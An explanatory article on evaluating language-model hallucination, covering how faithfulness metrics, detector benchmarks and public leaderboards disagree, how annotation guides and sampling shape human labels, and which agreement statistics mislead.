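Most published results are averages over many answers, such as a model's hallucination rate, a ranking of several models, or a detector's score. A metric's mistakes on single answers often don't cancel out, even over thousands of answers, so the choice of metric can change these results. On one dataset, two metrics with the same accuracy gave error rates more than 20 percentage points apart. In research on detectors, the usual metric has made some methods look much better than they are. A separate problem is that public leaderboards use the name "hallucination rate" for figures that measure different things.

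### Error rates for whole systems

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five metrics on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Three of the metrics were trained checkers from the MiniCheck series (Bespoke-7B, MiniCheck-FT5 and MiniCheck-RoBERTa), and two were language-model judges (GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo). One of the datasets, RAGTruth, has four parts with different tasks, which Godbole and Jia counted separately, for a total of 14 datasets.

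The benchmark ranks metrics by balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of sound items that a metric correctly passes. The two best metrics scored almost the same, Bespoke-7B with 77.4% and GPT-4-turbo with 76.2%, but they flagged quite different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both metrics flagged by the number that at least one flagged. This overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. (If two metrics flag 100 claims each and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%.) Agreement was worse where fewer than a quarter of the claims were unsupported. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong could therefore find a different list of problems depending on the metric.

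Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a metric makes. On ExpertQA, one of the datasets, GPT-4-turbo caught 53% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 32% of the supported ones. Bespoke-7B had the same balanced accuracy but caught about 68% and wrongly flagged about 47%. At these rates, if a system's true error rate were 20%, GPT-4-turbo would flag 36% of its claims (0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0.32) and Bespoke-7B would flag 51%. Both estimates are far too high, and the leaderboard score doesn't show this or the gap between them.

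Godbole and Jia measured such gaps by comparing each system's error rate under a metric with its rate under the human labels. The clearest case is TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries on which all five metrics had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. Bespoke-7B and the two judges gave every system a lower error rate than the human labels did, while the two smaller MiniCheck models gave higher ones. GPT-4-turbo understated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overstated it by 11.2 points. Two teams using different metrics on the same summaries could therefore disagree about whether the task is close to solved.

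The errors grew when Godbole and Jia combined claims into whole responses, to −18.3 points for GPT-4-turbo and +21.2 for MiniCheck-RoBERTa. They counted a response as sound only if all its claims were, so a single mistake by the metric can change the verdict. If a metric wrongly flags one sound sentence in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 41% of error-free five-sentence responses. Missed errors have the opposite effect, because a summary with one invented sentence passes if the metric misses it. For the system it judged worst, GPT-4-turbo's score was 12.9 points too low on claims and 29.8 on responses.

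The errors also varied by dataset and by system, so they can distort comparisons between systems. The judges that were too lenient on TofuEval-MediaSum were too strict on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth's news articles, GPT-4-turbo as a judge overstated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small systems of about 7 billion parameters, but by only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. A comparison between the two groups on that data would include about 6.5 points of difference caused by the metric.

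To test rankings, Godbole and Jia used the eight datasets that each have output from six systems, which gives 15 pairs of systems per dataset. They checked whether each metric led to the same conclusion as the human labels about which pairs differed significantly. On average, GPT-4-turbo was wrong on 26% of the pairs (about four of 15) and Bespoke-7B on 20% (about three).

Godbole and Jia call these pairs incorrectly ordered. In each one, either the metric or the human labels showed a significant difference between the systems, but not both. No metric put a system significantly ahead of one that people had rated significantly better. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the systems were too similar, and the labelled examples too few, to produce many clear differences that a metric could reverse. It does suggest that a large gap between two systems is safer to believe than a small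 one. Many papers on reducing hallucination report small gains on a single metric, and the risk is that the metric shows a significant improvement where human labels would not.

### Copied wording and long documents

Two of the biases that Godbole and Jia found help explain why the errors differ between systems. The first concerns how much of a claim's wording repeats the document. They measured this as the share of the claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document, then sorted the claims into five groups by that share.

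All five metrics were more likely to pass a claim that copied more of the document's wording, whether or not the document supported it. In summarization and long-form question answering, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They also wrongly flagged more of the supported claims with the lowest overlap. They tend to miss errors like "Output fell 45% in the first quarter" and to flag loose but accurate paraphrases. Trained checkers and judges therefore share some of ROUGE's weakness, to a smaller degree. A system that copies whole sentences can score better than one that rewrites them accurately, even though most readers would prefer the rewriting.

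The other bias affects metrics such as AlignScore that split a long document into chunks and check each claim against one chunk at a time. Suppose page 2 of a report names Lopez as the plant manager and page 30 mentions that the plant manager resigned. The claim "Lopez resigned" is correct, but no single chunk supports it.

To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-7B twice, once on whole documents and once on chunks of 500 tokens. On documents longer than 500 words, the version with chunks labelled claims as supported about 6% less often. They also calculated how much of a claim's overlap with the document is lost in the splitting:

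D = overlap(document, claim) − maxₖ overlap(chunkₖ, claim)

D is zero when one chunk contains all the matching word pairs, and above zero when the matches are spread over several chunks. When D was above zero, splitting changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of claims on 8 of 11 datasets, while the opposite change always stayed below 5%. Such a metric therefore puts a model that combines facts from distant parts of a document at a disadvantage, which should grow with document length.

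The version of GPT-4-turbo in this study dates from January 2024, and newer judges may be less biased. Godbole and Jia also treated the human labels as correct, although some of the claims may be ambiguous. They found that a modest number of labelled examples can reduce the errors in estimated rates. They still advise researchers who report that one system hallucinates less than another to check the metric's results on output from both.

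### False progress in detection research

*The Illusion of Progress* measured how strongly the choice of labels affects a hallucination detector's score. Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The researchers labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at the usual cut-off of 0.3, and once with a GPT-4o-mini judge, which had matched human labels much more closely than ROUGE-L in their own check. They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels.

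Three of the detectors use the model's uncertainty: perplexity, semantic entropy, and length-normalized entropy, which adjusts for the length of the answers. The other three use its internal states. Eigenscore measures how far those states spread across several answers, LogDet measures a similar spread within one answer, and eRank estimates how many dimensions the states occupy. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets when the prompt contained no example answers. The last row uses only the length of the answer.

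| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
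| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

On Llama's answers, eRank comes first among the six detectors with ROUGE labels and fourth with judge labels. The researchers, who had adapted eRank for this purpose themselves, write that it looked promising at first under ROUGE, and they present it as an example of how the metric can mislead people who develop new methods. Semantic entropy comes first for both models with judge labels but for neither with ROUGE labels.

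The size of the effect depends on the model. For Mistral, all six detectors score lower with judge labels, by 0.12 on average. For Llama, the average drop is 0.02, and three of the six improve. This is probably because Mistral often gave long answers despite the request to answer briefly, and ROUGE-L penalizes long answers. On NQ-Open, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were correct according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. When the prompt included five short example answers, the figures were closer, at 20.9% and 35.8%. For Llama, they were 28.1% and 29.2%.

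The best-known number from *The Illusion of Progress* is a performance drop of "up to 45.9%", which refers to perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a drop of 31.5%. The paper gets 45.9% by dividing the difference, 0.268, by the lower score instead of the starting score. Another of its tables, which compares prompts with and without examples, divides by the ROUGE score, so the percentages in the two tables are not comparable. The November 2025 conference version still gives 45.9% in its abstract.

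Neither percentage describes the loss very well, since guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity fell from 0.352 above that level to 0.084 above it, losing about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing. The corrected percentage is smaller than the published one, but the finding is, if anything, more serious. This drop is also the largest among the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset, and a poor guide to the typical one.

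The paper reports even larger drops for the area under the precision-recall curve, but these deserve less weight. A useless detector's score on that measure equals the share of answers labelled as hallucinated. For Mistral on NQ-Open, this share is 92% with ROUGE labels and 61% with judge labels, so switching from ROUGE to judge labels would lower even a useless detector's score by 31 percentage points.

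When ROUGE supplied the labels, as is usual, answer length detected hallucinations better than all six detectors for both models. Some of the detectors may measure little more than length. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length, for example, was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In a further test, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding information, and four repetitions raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

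Length lost most of its advantage with judge labels but remained competitive, because wrong answers did tend to be longer. With example answers in the prompt, the best length measure had an average AUROC of 0.751 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, against 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. The scores were close, but length beat semantic entropy in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset and tied in another, although the paper describes length as rivalling or exceeding such detectors. Any new detector should at least have to beat length.

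The labels also change which of the two models looks more accurate. ROUGE puts Llama ahead of Mistral in all six comparisons (three datasets, with and without example answers). The judge puts Mistral ahead in four, two of them by 0.3 points. On SQuAD without example answers, ROUGE accepts 20.2% of Llama's answers and 5.8% of Mistral's, while the judge accepts 25.0% and 25.3%.

Replacing ROUGE with another older metric would probably not help. The researchers also compared BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval with the judge's labels, and ROUGE had the highest AUROC of the five for both models when the prompt had no examples (0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral). ROUGE scores therefore ranked answers better than the ROUGE labels suggest, and part of the problem is the fixed cut-off of 0.3. These results come from two fairly small models and short factual questions, and the judge also makes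 mistakes, but they are still good reason to distrust a ranking of detectors based only on ROUGE labels.

Better labels won't be enough to show which detectors work, because the test data can also make them look better than they are. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that once it controlled for a confounding effect, leading detectors did no better than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. All the methods it analysed performed close to chance on new kinds of data. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, listed properties that a test set for detectors should have and found no existing test set with all of them.

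### What leaderboards mean by a hallucination rate

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and Grok 4 both did well on one hallucination leaderboard and poorly on another. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro came first of 40 models on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, its hallucination rate was 13.6%, too high for the top 25. Grok 4 was one of only four models with a positive score on AA-Omniscience, but its rate on Vectara's leaderboard was above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, led Vectara's leaderboard with 3.3%.

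These results don't contradict each other, because the two leaderboards set different tasks, and a model can answer factual questions well but still add unsupported details to a summary. Vectara measures faithfulness by asking a model to summarize an article using only that article. Its trained checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. AA-Omniscience measures a kind of factuality. It asks questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and tests whether a model answers correctly and whether it declines to answer when it can't.

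Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, publishes three main figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score, from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator:

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has a rate of 4%, which means that when it can't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time. The rate is not the share of all its answers that are false.

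A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, or about 57%. A much weaker model that answers 10% of the questions correctly and 13% of the rest wrongly would also give wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, but its hallucination rate would be 13%.

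Very small models can do well on this measure for the same reason. MiniCPM5-1B, which has roughly a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate (1%) on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark. Such a model presumably knows little and declines often, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

The way a leaderboard treats refusals can reverse a ranking, even if everyone agrees on whether each answer is correct. Suppose two models receive the same 100 questions. Model A answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40. Model B answers 70 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 10.

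| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 10% | 20% | A |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions attempted | 17% | 22% | A |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 20% | 67% | A |
| Wrong answers and refusals, as a share of all questions | 50% | 30% | B |
| Correct answers minus wrong answers | 40 | 50 | B |

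Vectara uses the denominator in the second row, which excludes refusals, and separately reports how often a model produced a summary. The third row is Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, and the last is its net score. The fourth row follows *The Illusion of Progress*, which counts a refusal as a hallucination. Depending on the definition, model A's "hallucination rate" could honestly be reported as anything from 10% to 50%. In a medical setting, where a wrong answer may do far more harm than a refusal, model A is probably safer. Someone who can easily check the answers may prefer model B.

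Changing the test also changes the scores. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it introduced version 1.1 in October 2026, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. Vectara replaced its original set of about 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and changed its prompt. The new rates are much higher, so one model's old rate cannot be compared with another's new rate, even though both come from Vectara's leaderboard.

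However, some differences between leaderboards are real disagreements about faithfulness. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FaithJudge, a language-model judge intended to improve on Vectara's original leaderboard. Some of the team work at Vectara. Before judging a response, FaithJudge reads several other responses to the same source that people have already labelled.

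FaithJudge reports far higher hallucination rates than HHEM. In April 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which uses HHEM, listed rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 1.2% for GPT-4.5. FaithJudge's rates were 12.52% and 11.94%. The order of the two models also changes, but they are less than one point apart on both leaderboards, so this may be noise. The rise from about 1% to about 12% is harder to dismiss as noise, and a company would need very different safeguards if one summary in eight were bad instead of one in a hundred.

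Part of the jump may come from the tasks, because FaithJudge's figures cover other kinds of writing besides summaries. Running HHEM and FaithJudge on the same responses and checking a sample by hand would show how much comes from the metric. The same check would help explain Vectara's newer results, in which hallucination rates are higher for longer articles and exceed 10% for several reasoning models. Long articles may well be harder to summarize, and reasoning models may add more inferences of their own. But a checker that misses evidence in long documents, or wrongly flags wording that differs from the source, could produce the same pattern.

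## Defining hallucination and collecting human judgments to check against

To find out whether a metric works on a particular kind of text, someone has to label a sample by hand and compare the metric's output with the labels. The result also depends on how the sample was chosen and labelled. Annotators with different instructions can label the same answer differently, and a sample of unusually difficult answers makes every metric look worse than it would in normal use.

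### Decisions for the annotation guide

Suppose a museum's chatbot answers visitors from a notice whose full text is "The museum opens at 10 am. Children enter free." The notice is out of date, because the museum now opens at 9 am. An annotation guide, the written instructions for the people who label the answers, could class each of these replies as a hallucination or not.

| Reply | Hallucinated if the guide | Sound if the guide |
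|---|---|---|
| "The museum opens at 10 am." | takes the world as the standard | takes the notice as the standard |
| "Children enter free, and there is a café." (There is.) | requires the notice to support everything | allows true additions |
| "I'm afraid I can't answer that." | treats a refusal as a wrong answer | looks only for false or unsupported content |
| "Museums are a great day out!" | fails whatever the notice doesn't support | exempts opinions and small talk |
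| "The museum opens at 10 am. Children enter free. Dogs are welcome." (They aren't.) | labels whole replies | labels sentences, in which case two of the three pass |

*TRUE* uses the source as its standard, on the grounds that judging whether a statement is true in the world depends on the rater's own knowledge, values and beliefs. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labelled summaries, does the same.

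The source standard makes labelling easier, but it doesn't count errors that the model copied from a bad source. A hospital that needs its chatbot's advice to be true has to use the world standard and give annotators the time and material to look things up. Gharsallah and colleagues use another standard, a reference answer, for open questions that come without a source passage.

Under a strict source standard, a statement the source doesn't support is a hallucination even if it is true. Kulkarni and colleagues' judge prompt for the Begin dialogues follows this rule. Their prompt for FaithDial is even stricter, perhaps by accident. It shows the judge the source passage, but its answer options compare the reply only with an expert's reply. If the passage contains two facts and the expert used one, a reply that states both counts as hallucinated, although the passage supports both.

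Bao and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no decision on true additions by giving them a label of their own. Annotators mark each suspect passage of a summary in one of three ways:

- Benign: clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept it.
- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- Unwanted: clearly a hallucination, and not benign.

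Each summary gets the worst label given to any part of it, on a scale from unwanted (the worst) to benign (the mildest). Anyone who uses the data can then choose a definition of hallucination. The table gives the resulting hallucination rates for four of the ten models, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Adding questionable | Adding benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
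| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3% (9) | 77.3% (8) | 84.0% (8) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 21 points better than Mistral-7B if only unwanted hallucinations count, but about level with it if all hallucinations do, because the worst thing annotators found in 21% of Claude's summaries was a benign addition. Small gaps in the table mean little, since each model wrote only 75 of the summaries. A rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and Claude and Mistral-7B differ by only one summary in the last column.

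The way refusals are counted can reverse the direction of a result. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, but it also reports their number, so readers can recalculate the rate without them. Llama 3.1-8B declined 139 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt contained no example answers and 692 when it contained five. With refusals counted as hallucinations, adding the examples raised the model's hallucination rate from 56.8% to 70.8%. But the share of all questions that it answered wrongly fell slightly, from 53.0% to 51.6%. The share of attempted questions that it answered wrongly rose from 55% to 64%. A guide should therefore give refusals a separate label so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

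There is no settled way to score vague replies, such as the generic ones in Begin. *TRUE* counts them as unfaithful, which penalizes a chatbot for harmless small talk. Kulkarni and colleagues leave them out, which lets a chatbot improve its score by dodging questions. Opinions are a related problem. *TRUE*'s definition covers only factual statements, so a reply that claims never to have heard of stamps and then correctly defines philately should count as faithful. But entailment classifiers treat the opening remark as a claim to verify. Such statements misled metrics in 10 of the 62 dialogue replies that the researchers examined by hand.

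The guide also has to specify what unit of text gets a label and how labels are combined. Many older summarization datasets have a label for each sentence, and *TRUE* counts a summary as sound only if every sentence is. The rule for combining different annotators' labels can matter as much. *TRUE* takes the majority vote of three people for the FRANK summaries, but for another dataset, SummEval, it requires all three experts to give the top score. Suppose three annotators each wrongly flag 10% of sound answers and catch 80% of hallucinated ones, independently of one another. If one flag is enough to fail an answer, 27% of the sound answers and 99% of the hallucinated ones will fail. With a majority vote, 3% of the sound answers and 90% of the hallucinated ones will fail.

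### Which answers to label

Good models produce mostly sound summaries, so a random sample may contain few hallucinations, and annotators will spend much of their time on easy cases. Bao and colleagues therefore searched for summaries on which metrics disagreed. They took passages from Vectara's leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models, and ran five metrics on the summaries: two trained checkers from Google, Vectara's own HHEM, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. They ranked the passages by the number of disputed summaries and kept the top 115, each with at least seven disputed summaries out of ten. Removing noisy passages left 75, with 750 summaries.

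This kind of sample is good for studying how metrics fail. For 9 of 13 metrics, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the metric labeled consistent. The MiniCheck models missed fewer of these but raised more false alarms. RAGAS with GPT-4o had the best balanced accuracy, at 62.3%, and many metrics were within a few points of the 50% expected from guessing.

Neither the models' hallucination rates nor the metrics' accuracy carries over to ordinary output, as Bao and colleagues warn. The rates of 40% to 73% for unwanted hallucinations come from passages chosen because they caused trouble, including some written to trick models. The way examples were chosen also partly explains the metrics' low scores, because when five metrics disagree about a summary, at least one must be wrong, however accurate they all are on everything else.

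The selection may also distort the comparison between metrics. Neither RAGAS nor the o1-mini judge, which scored 61.2%, was among the five metrics used to pick the summaries. Bao and colleagues give scores for four of those five, and all four were lower, including GPT-4o, which scored 56.2% with the same simple prompt. But selection can't fully explain the gap, because AlignScore and MiniCheck weren't among the five either and scored between 50% and 55%.

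A sample chosen by disagreement also leaves out the errors that all the metrics share. Bao and colleagues reason that automatic systems can reliably catch obvious hallucinations, so people need not label them. But five metrics can agree on a verdict and all be wrong, and this method will rarely select such a summary. (It will sometimes, because up to three in ten summaries for each passage may be undisputed.)

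The human study in *The Illusion of Progress* has a similar limitation. The paper's case for replacing ROUGE with a judge is based on this study, which covers 200 answers by one model, Mistral-7B, to questions from one dataset, NQ-Open. Three annotators labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals were then counted as incorrect. The annotators were unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers. They agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.799).

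Measured against these labels, the judge had an F1 of 0.832 and ROUGE had 0.565. The following counts are inferred, but they reproduce all the published figures for both methods. People marked 70 of the 200 answers as wrong. The judge flagged 91 answers, 67 of them correctly, while ROUGE flagged 167, also 67 of them correctly. ROUGE therefore caught as many wrong answers as the judge, but it also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, compared with 24 for the judge. The paper's abstract describes this result correctly, but its discussion of the study reverses it, stating that ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations.

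The researchers deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and the judge conflicted. The main text describes a balanced selection, which is consistent with the counts, since they allow for between 76 and 130 conflicts. An appendix suggests that the two conflicted on all 200 answers, but that can't be right. Exactly one of them would then have caught each wrong answer, and their hit rates would add up to 100%, whereas each caught 95.7%.

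Even so, the sample is unlike the rest of the data. The annotators accepted 65% of its answers, while the judge accepted 36% to 39% of all Mistral's answers on NQ-Open, depending on the prompt. Most conflicts are correct answers that ROUGE rejects, so adding conflicts overrepresents ROUGE's typical mistake. On Mistral's full output for the three datasets, ROUGE's average F1 was 0.757 without example answers in the prompt and 0.820 with them. Those figures aren't directly comparable because they use the judge's labels instead of human ones, but they suggest that 0.565 understates ROUGE's F1 on ordinary answers. The study does show that the judge is better than ROUGE where the two conflict.

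A team can oversample hard cases and still estimate the overall hallucination rate if it records how it drew the sample. Suppose several metrics agree on 900 of 1,000 answers and disagree on the other 100. Annotators label all 100 disputed answers and find 50 hallucinated, then label a random 100 of the remaining 900 and find 4. The simple average over the labels is 27%, which is too high because disputed answers make up half the labels but only a tenth of all answers. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,000 answers gives 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 4% = 8.6%.

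### Why annotators agree more on some datasets than on others

Published agreement between annotators ranges from nearly perfect to mediocre. Two datasets from 2026 are at the higher end. In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked two people with medical backgrounds to check models' answers and reasoning about medical images. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) planted errors in sound texts in four languages and had two native speakers of each language identify them. Most of the figures below are Cohen's kappa, but the two from Bao and colleagues are Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that allows for more than two annotators.

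| Study | What annotators did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Compared a final answer with a reference answer | 0.92 |
| Yang and colleagues | Compared steps of reasoning with reference steps | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues, English | Named the type of one planted error | 0.83 |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues, Hindi | The same | 0.74 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Marked answers for factual correctness | 0.81 |
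| *The Illusion of Progress* | Marked answers as correct, incorrect or a refusal | 0.80 |
| Bao and colleagues, consistent or unwanted | Compared a summary with its passage | 0.75 |
| Bao and colleagues, with questionable as a third class | The same | 0.58 |

Agreement seems to depend more on the difficulty of the task than on the skill of the annotators. Most of Bao and colleagues' 11 annotators were experts in hallucination detection, and about half had published on it at leading conferences. Yet they agreed less than the friends and acquaintances who marked short answers for *The Illusion of Progress*. Bao and colleagues' annotators had to check every part of a summary against a passage of typically 100 to 400 words, and the researchers had chosen the summaries because they were disputed. Abdaljalil and colleagues' annotators saw each edited text next to the original, so they could find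 its single planted error by comparing the two.

Agreement also depends on the number of categories. When Bao and colleagues kept questionable cases as a separate category, agreement fell from 0.75 to 0.58. The category is still worth keeping, because without it annotators would have to label such cases either sound or hallucinated, and their disagreement would be hidden among the clear labels.

Bao and colleagues' annotators first worked alone, and their agreement was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their differences, with encouragement to keep their verdicts if they felt confident, and agreement rose sharply. The published figures appear to come from after the discussion. If so, they don't show how often two people would independently reach the same verdict. The very low first-round agreement suggests that even specialists miss many hallucinations when working alone.

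The lower agreement in Hindi and Turkish is hard to interpret. Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute it partly to linguistic complexity, but ungrammatical text and an ambiguous label might also explain some of the gap. They machine-translated the texts from English. Native speakers checked the translations, but planting errors in them afterwards often made the Hindi and Turkish versions ungrammatical. Annotators had to give ungrammatical texts the same null label as texts without a hallucination.

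High agreement between annotators doesn't show that their labels are right. Yang and colleagues' annotators compared each model's reasoning with a reference written by another language model. A second model had checked these references, but only for format and for consistency with the correct answer. If a reference contained a medical error that didn't affect the answer, two careful annotators could both label a model's correct reasoning a hallucination because it differed from the reference. Low agreement on natural text may mean that the question has no clear answer. Noisy labels also limit the score that even a perfect metric could reach.

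### When the label is wrong and the metric is right

Besides the two groups of items already mentioned, the hand check of labels in *TRUE* covered 100 on which only one or two of the three best metrics contradicted the label:

| Items | Examined | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the best metrics contradicted the label | 80 | 35 (44%) |
| One or two of the three contradicted it | 100 | 27 (27%) |
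| Random sample | 100 | 10 (10%) |

A label is more likely to be wrong when more metrics contradict it. Rechecking labels that all three metrics contradict finds over four times as many errors per item as rechecking labels at random. *TRUE* therefore suggests using metrics to clean data, and cites earlier work by Freitag and colleagues in which metrics were sometimes better than non-expert annotators.

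There are good reasons to expect this. A crowd worker paid by the item may skim a long article and miss the sentence that supports a claim, whereas a metric processes all of the text and applies the same rule to every item.

But in 45 of the 80 cases in the same table, the label was right and all three metrics were wrong, so even when the metrics all contradicted a label, they were more likely to be wrong than right. (With only 80 items, the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from about a third to a little over a half.) Metrics trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among three of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent readers. Untrained workers are also a low standard, and a metric that does better than one hurried worker may still do worse than two trained annotators who have discussed their judgments.

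Metrics are useful for deciding which labels to recheck, but they shouldn't replace the labels. Even rechecking can favour the metric used to choose the items. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and metrics A and B each give the right verdict on 85% of the answers. Their mistakes are independent of each other and of the label errors. Against the original labels, both score 78%. A team rechecks every answer where A's verdict differs from the label and corrects the 85 wrong labels among them. A's score rises to 86.5% and B's to 84%, although they are equally good, because the 15 wrong labels that remain are the ones that matched A's verdicts. Rechecking the labels that differ from either metric's verdict would treat the two equally, and a random check of the remaining labels would show how many errors are left.

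### A procedure for collecting labels

1. Write the guide before collecting any labels. It should settle the standard, true additions, refusals, vague replies, opinions and the unit, with a worked example for each. If one of the metrics is a language-model judge, its prompt should use the same definitions.

2. Try the guide on a few dozen items. Bao and colleagues used 30, and found that their annotators didn't know the European sports terms in many passages and that some passages contradicted themselves. They removed both kinds before the main work began.

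3. Draw a random sample of ordinary output, and add disputed items if hard cases are of interest. Record which items came from which group and how large each group is in the full data.

4. Choose annotators who know the subject and the language, and train them on items with agreed labels. Hide the name of the model and every metric's verdict.

5. Get at least two independent labels for each item. One of the datasets in *TRUE* has a single annotator for each reply, which makes it impossible to measure agreement or to notice a slip. Ask annotators to mark the words at fault and give a reason, because a later reader can check a reason but not a bare label.

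6. Provide a label for unclear cases and a separate one for damaged or unreadable text. Annotators who have to guess will add noise to the clear categories.

7. Calculate agreement before anyone discusses the items, and publish that figure. Then let the annotators discuss their differences, with a third person to decide where they can't agree. If the third person finds both readings reasonable, the item should keep the unclear label. Store the original labels along with the final ones.

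8. Recheck the items on which any strong metric contradicts the final label, mixed with a random selection of the others. The people who recheck them shouldn't know which are which. Finally, score each metric twice, once without the unclear items and once with all of them counted as hallucinated. If the order of the metrics changes, the choice between them depends on the definition, and more labels of the same kind won't settle it.

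## Measuring agreement, and how the statistics mislead

Researchers usually use a single statistic to summarise how well a metric matches human labels on a sample of answers, and the choice of statistic can decide the result. On one part of the Begin dialogues, labelling every reply hallucinated beats a language-model judge on weighted F1 but does no better than guessing on balanced accuracy. Agreement between two metrics can also mislead, since two fairly good metrics can agree weakly and two useless ones can agree almost perfectly.

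### What each statistic measures

Pearson's correlation, r, shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For metric scores x and human scores y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of scores, so a judge that scores every answer two points lower than people do still gets r = 1. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 language-model judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on Cohen's kappa, which compares the labels themselves.

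Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so only the order of the scores matters. Kendall's τ also concerns order, but it counts pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Nine systems form 36 pairs. A τ of 0.89 means that 34 pairs are in the same order and 2 are reversed, while 0.67 means 30 and 6.

Cohen's kappa applies to labels:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

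Here pₒ is the share of items that both sides label the same way, and pₑ is the share that would match if each side kept its own rate of flagging but chose the items at random. *Judging the Judges* (2024) recommends reporting Scott's π, which is similar to kappa, alongside plain percentage agreement.

PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall is the hit rate. Moving the cut-off from strict to lenient traces the curve, and the area under it is the average precision over all hit rates.

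| Statistic | Question | Value for a useless metric |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | Do the two sets of scores follow a straight line? | 0 |
| Spearman's correlation | Do the two sets put the items in the same order? | 0 |
| Kendall's τ | How many more pairs are in the same order than reversed? | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | Do the labels match more often than chance would explain? | 0 |
| AUROC | How often does a hallucinated answer score worse than a sound one? | 0.5 |
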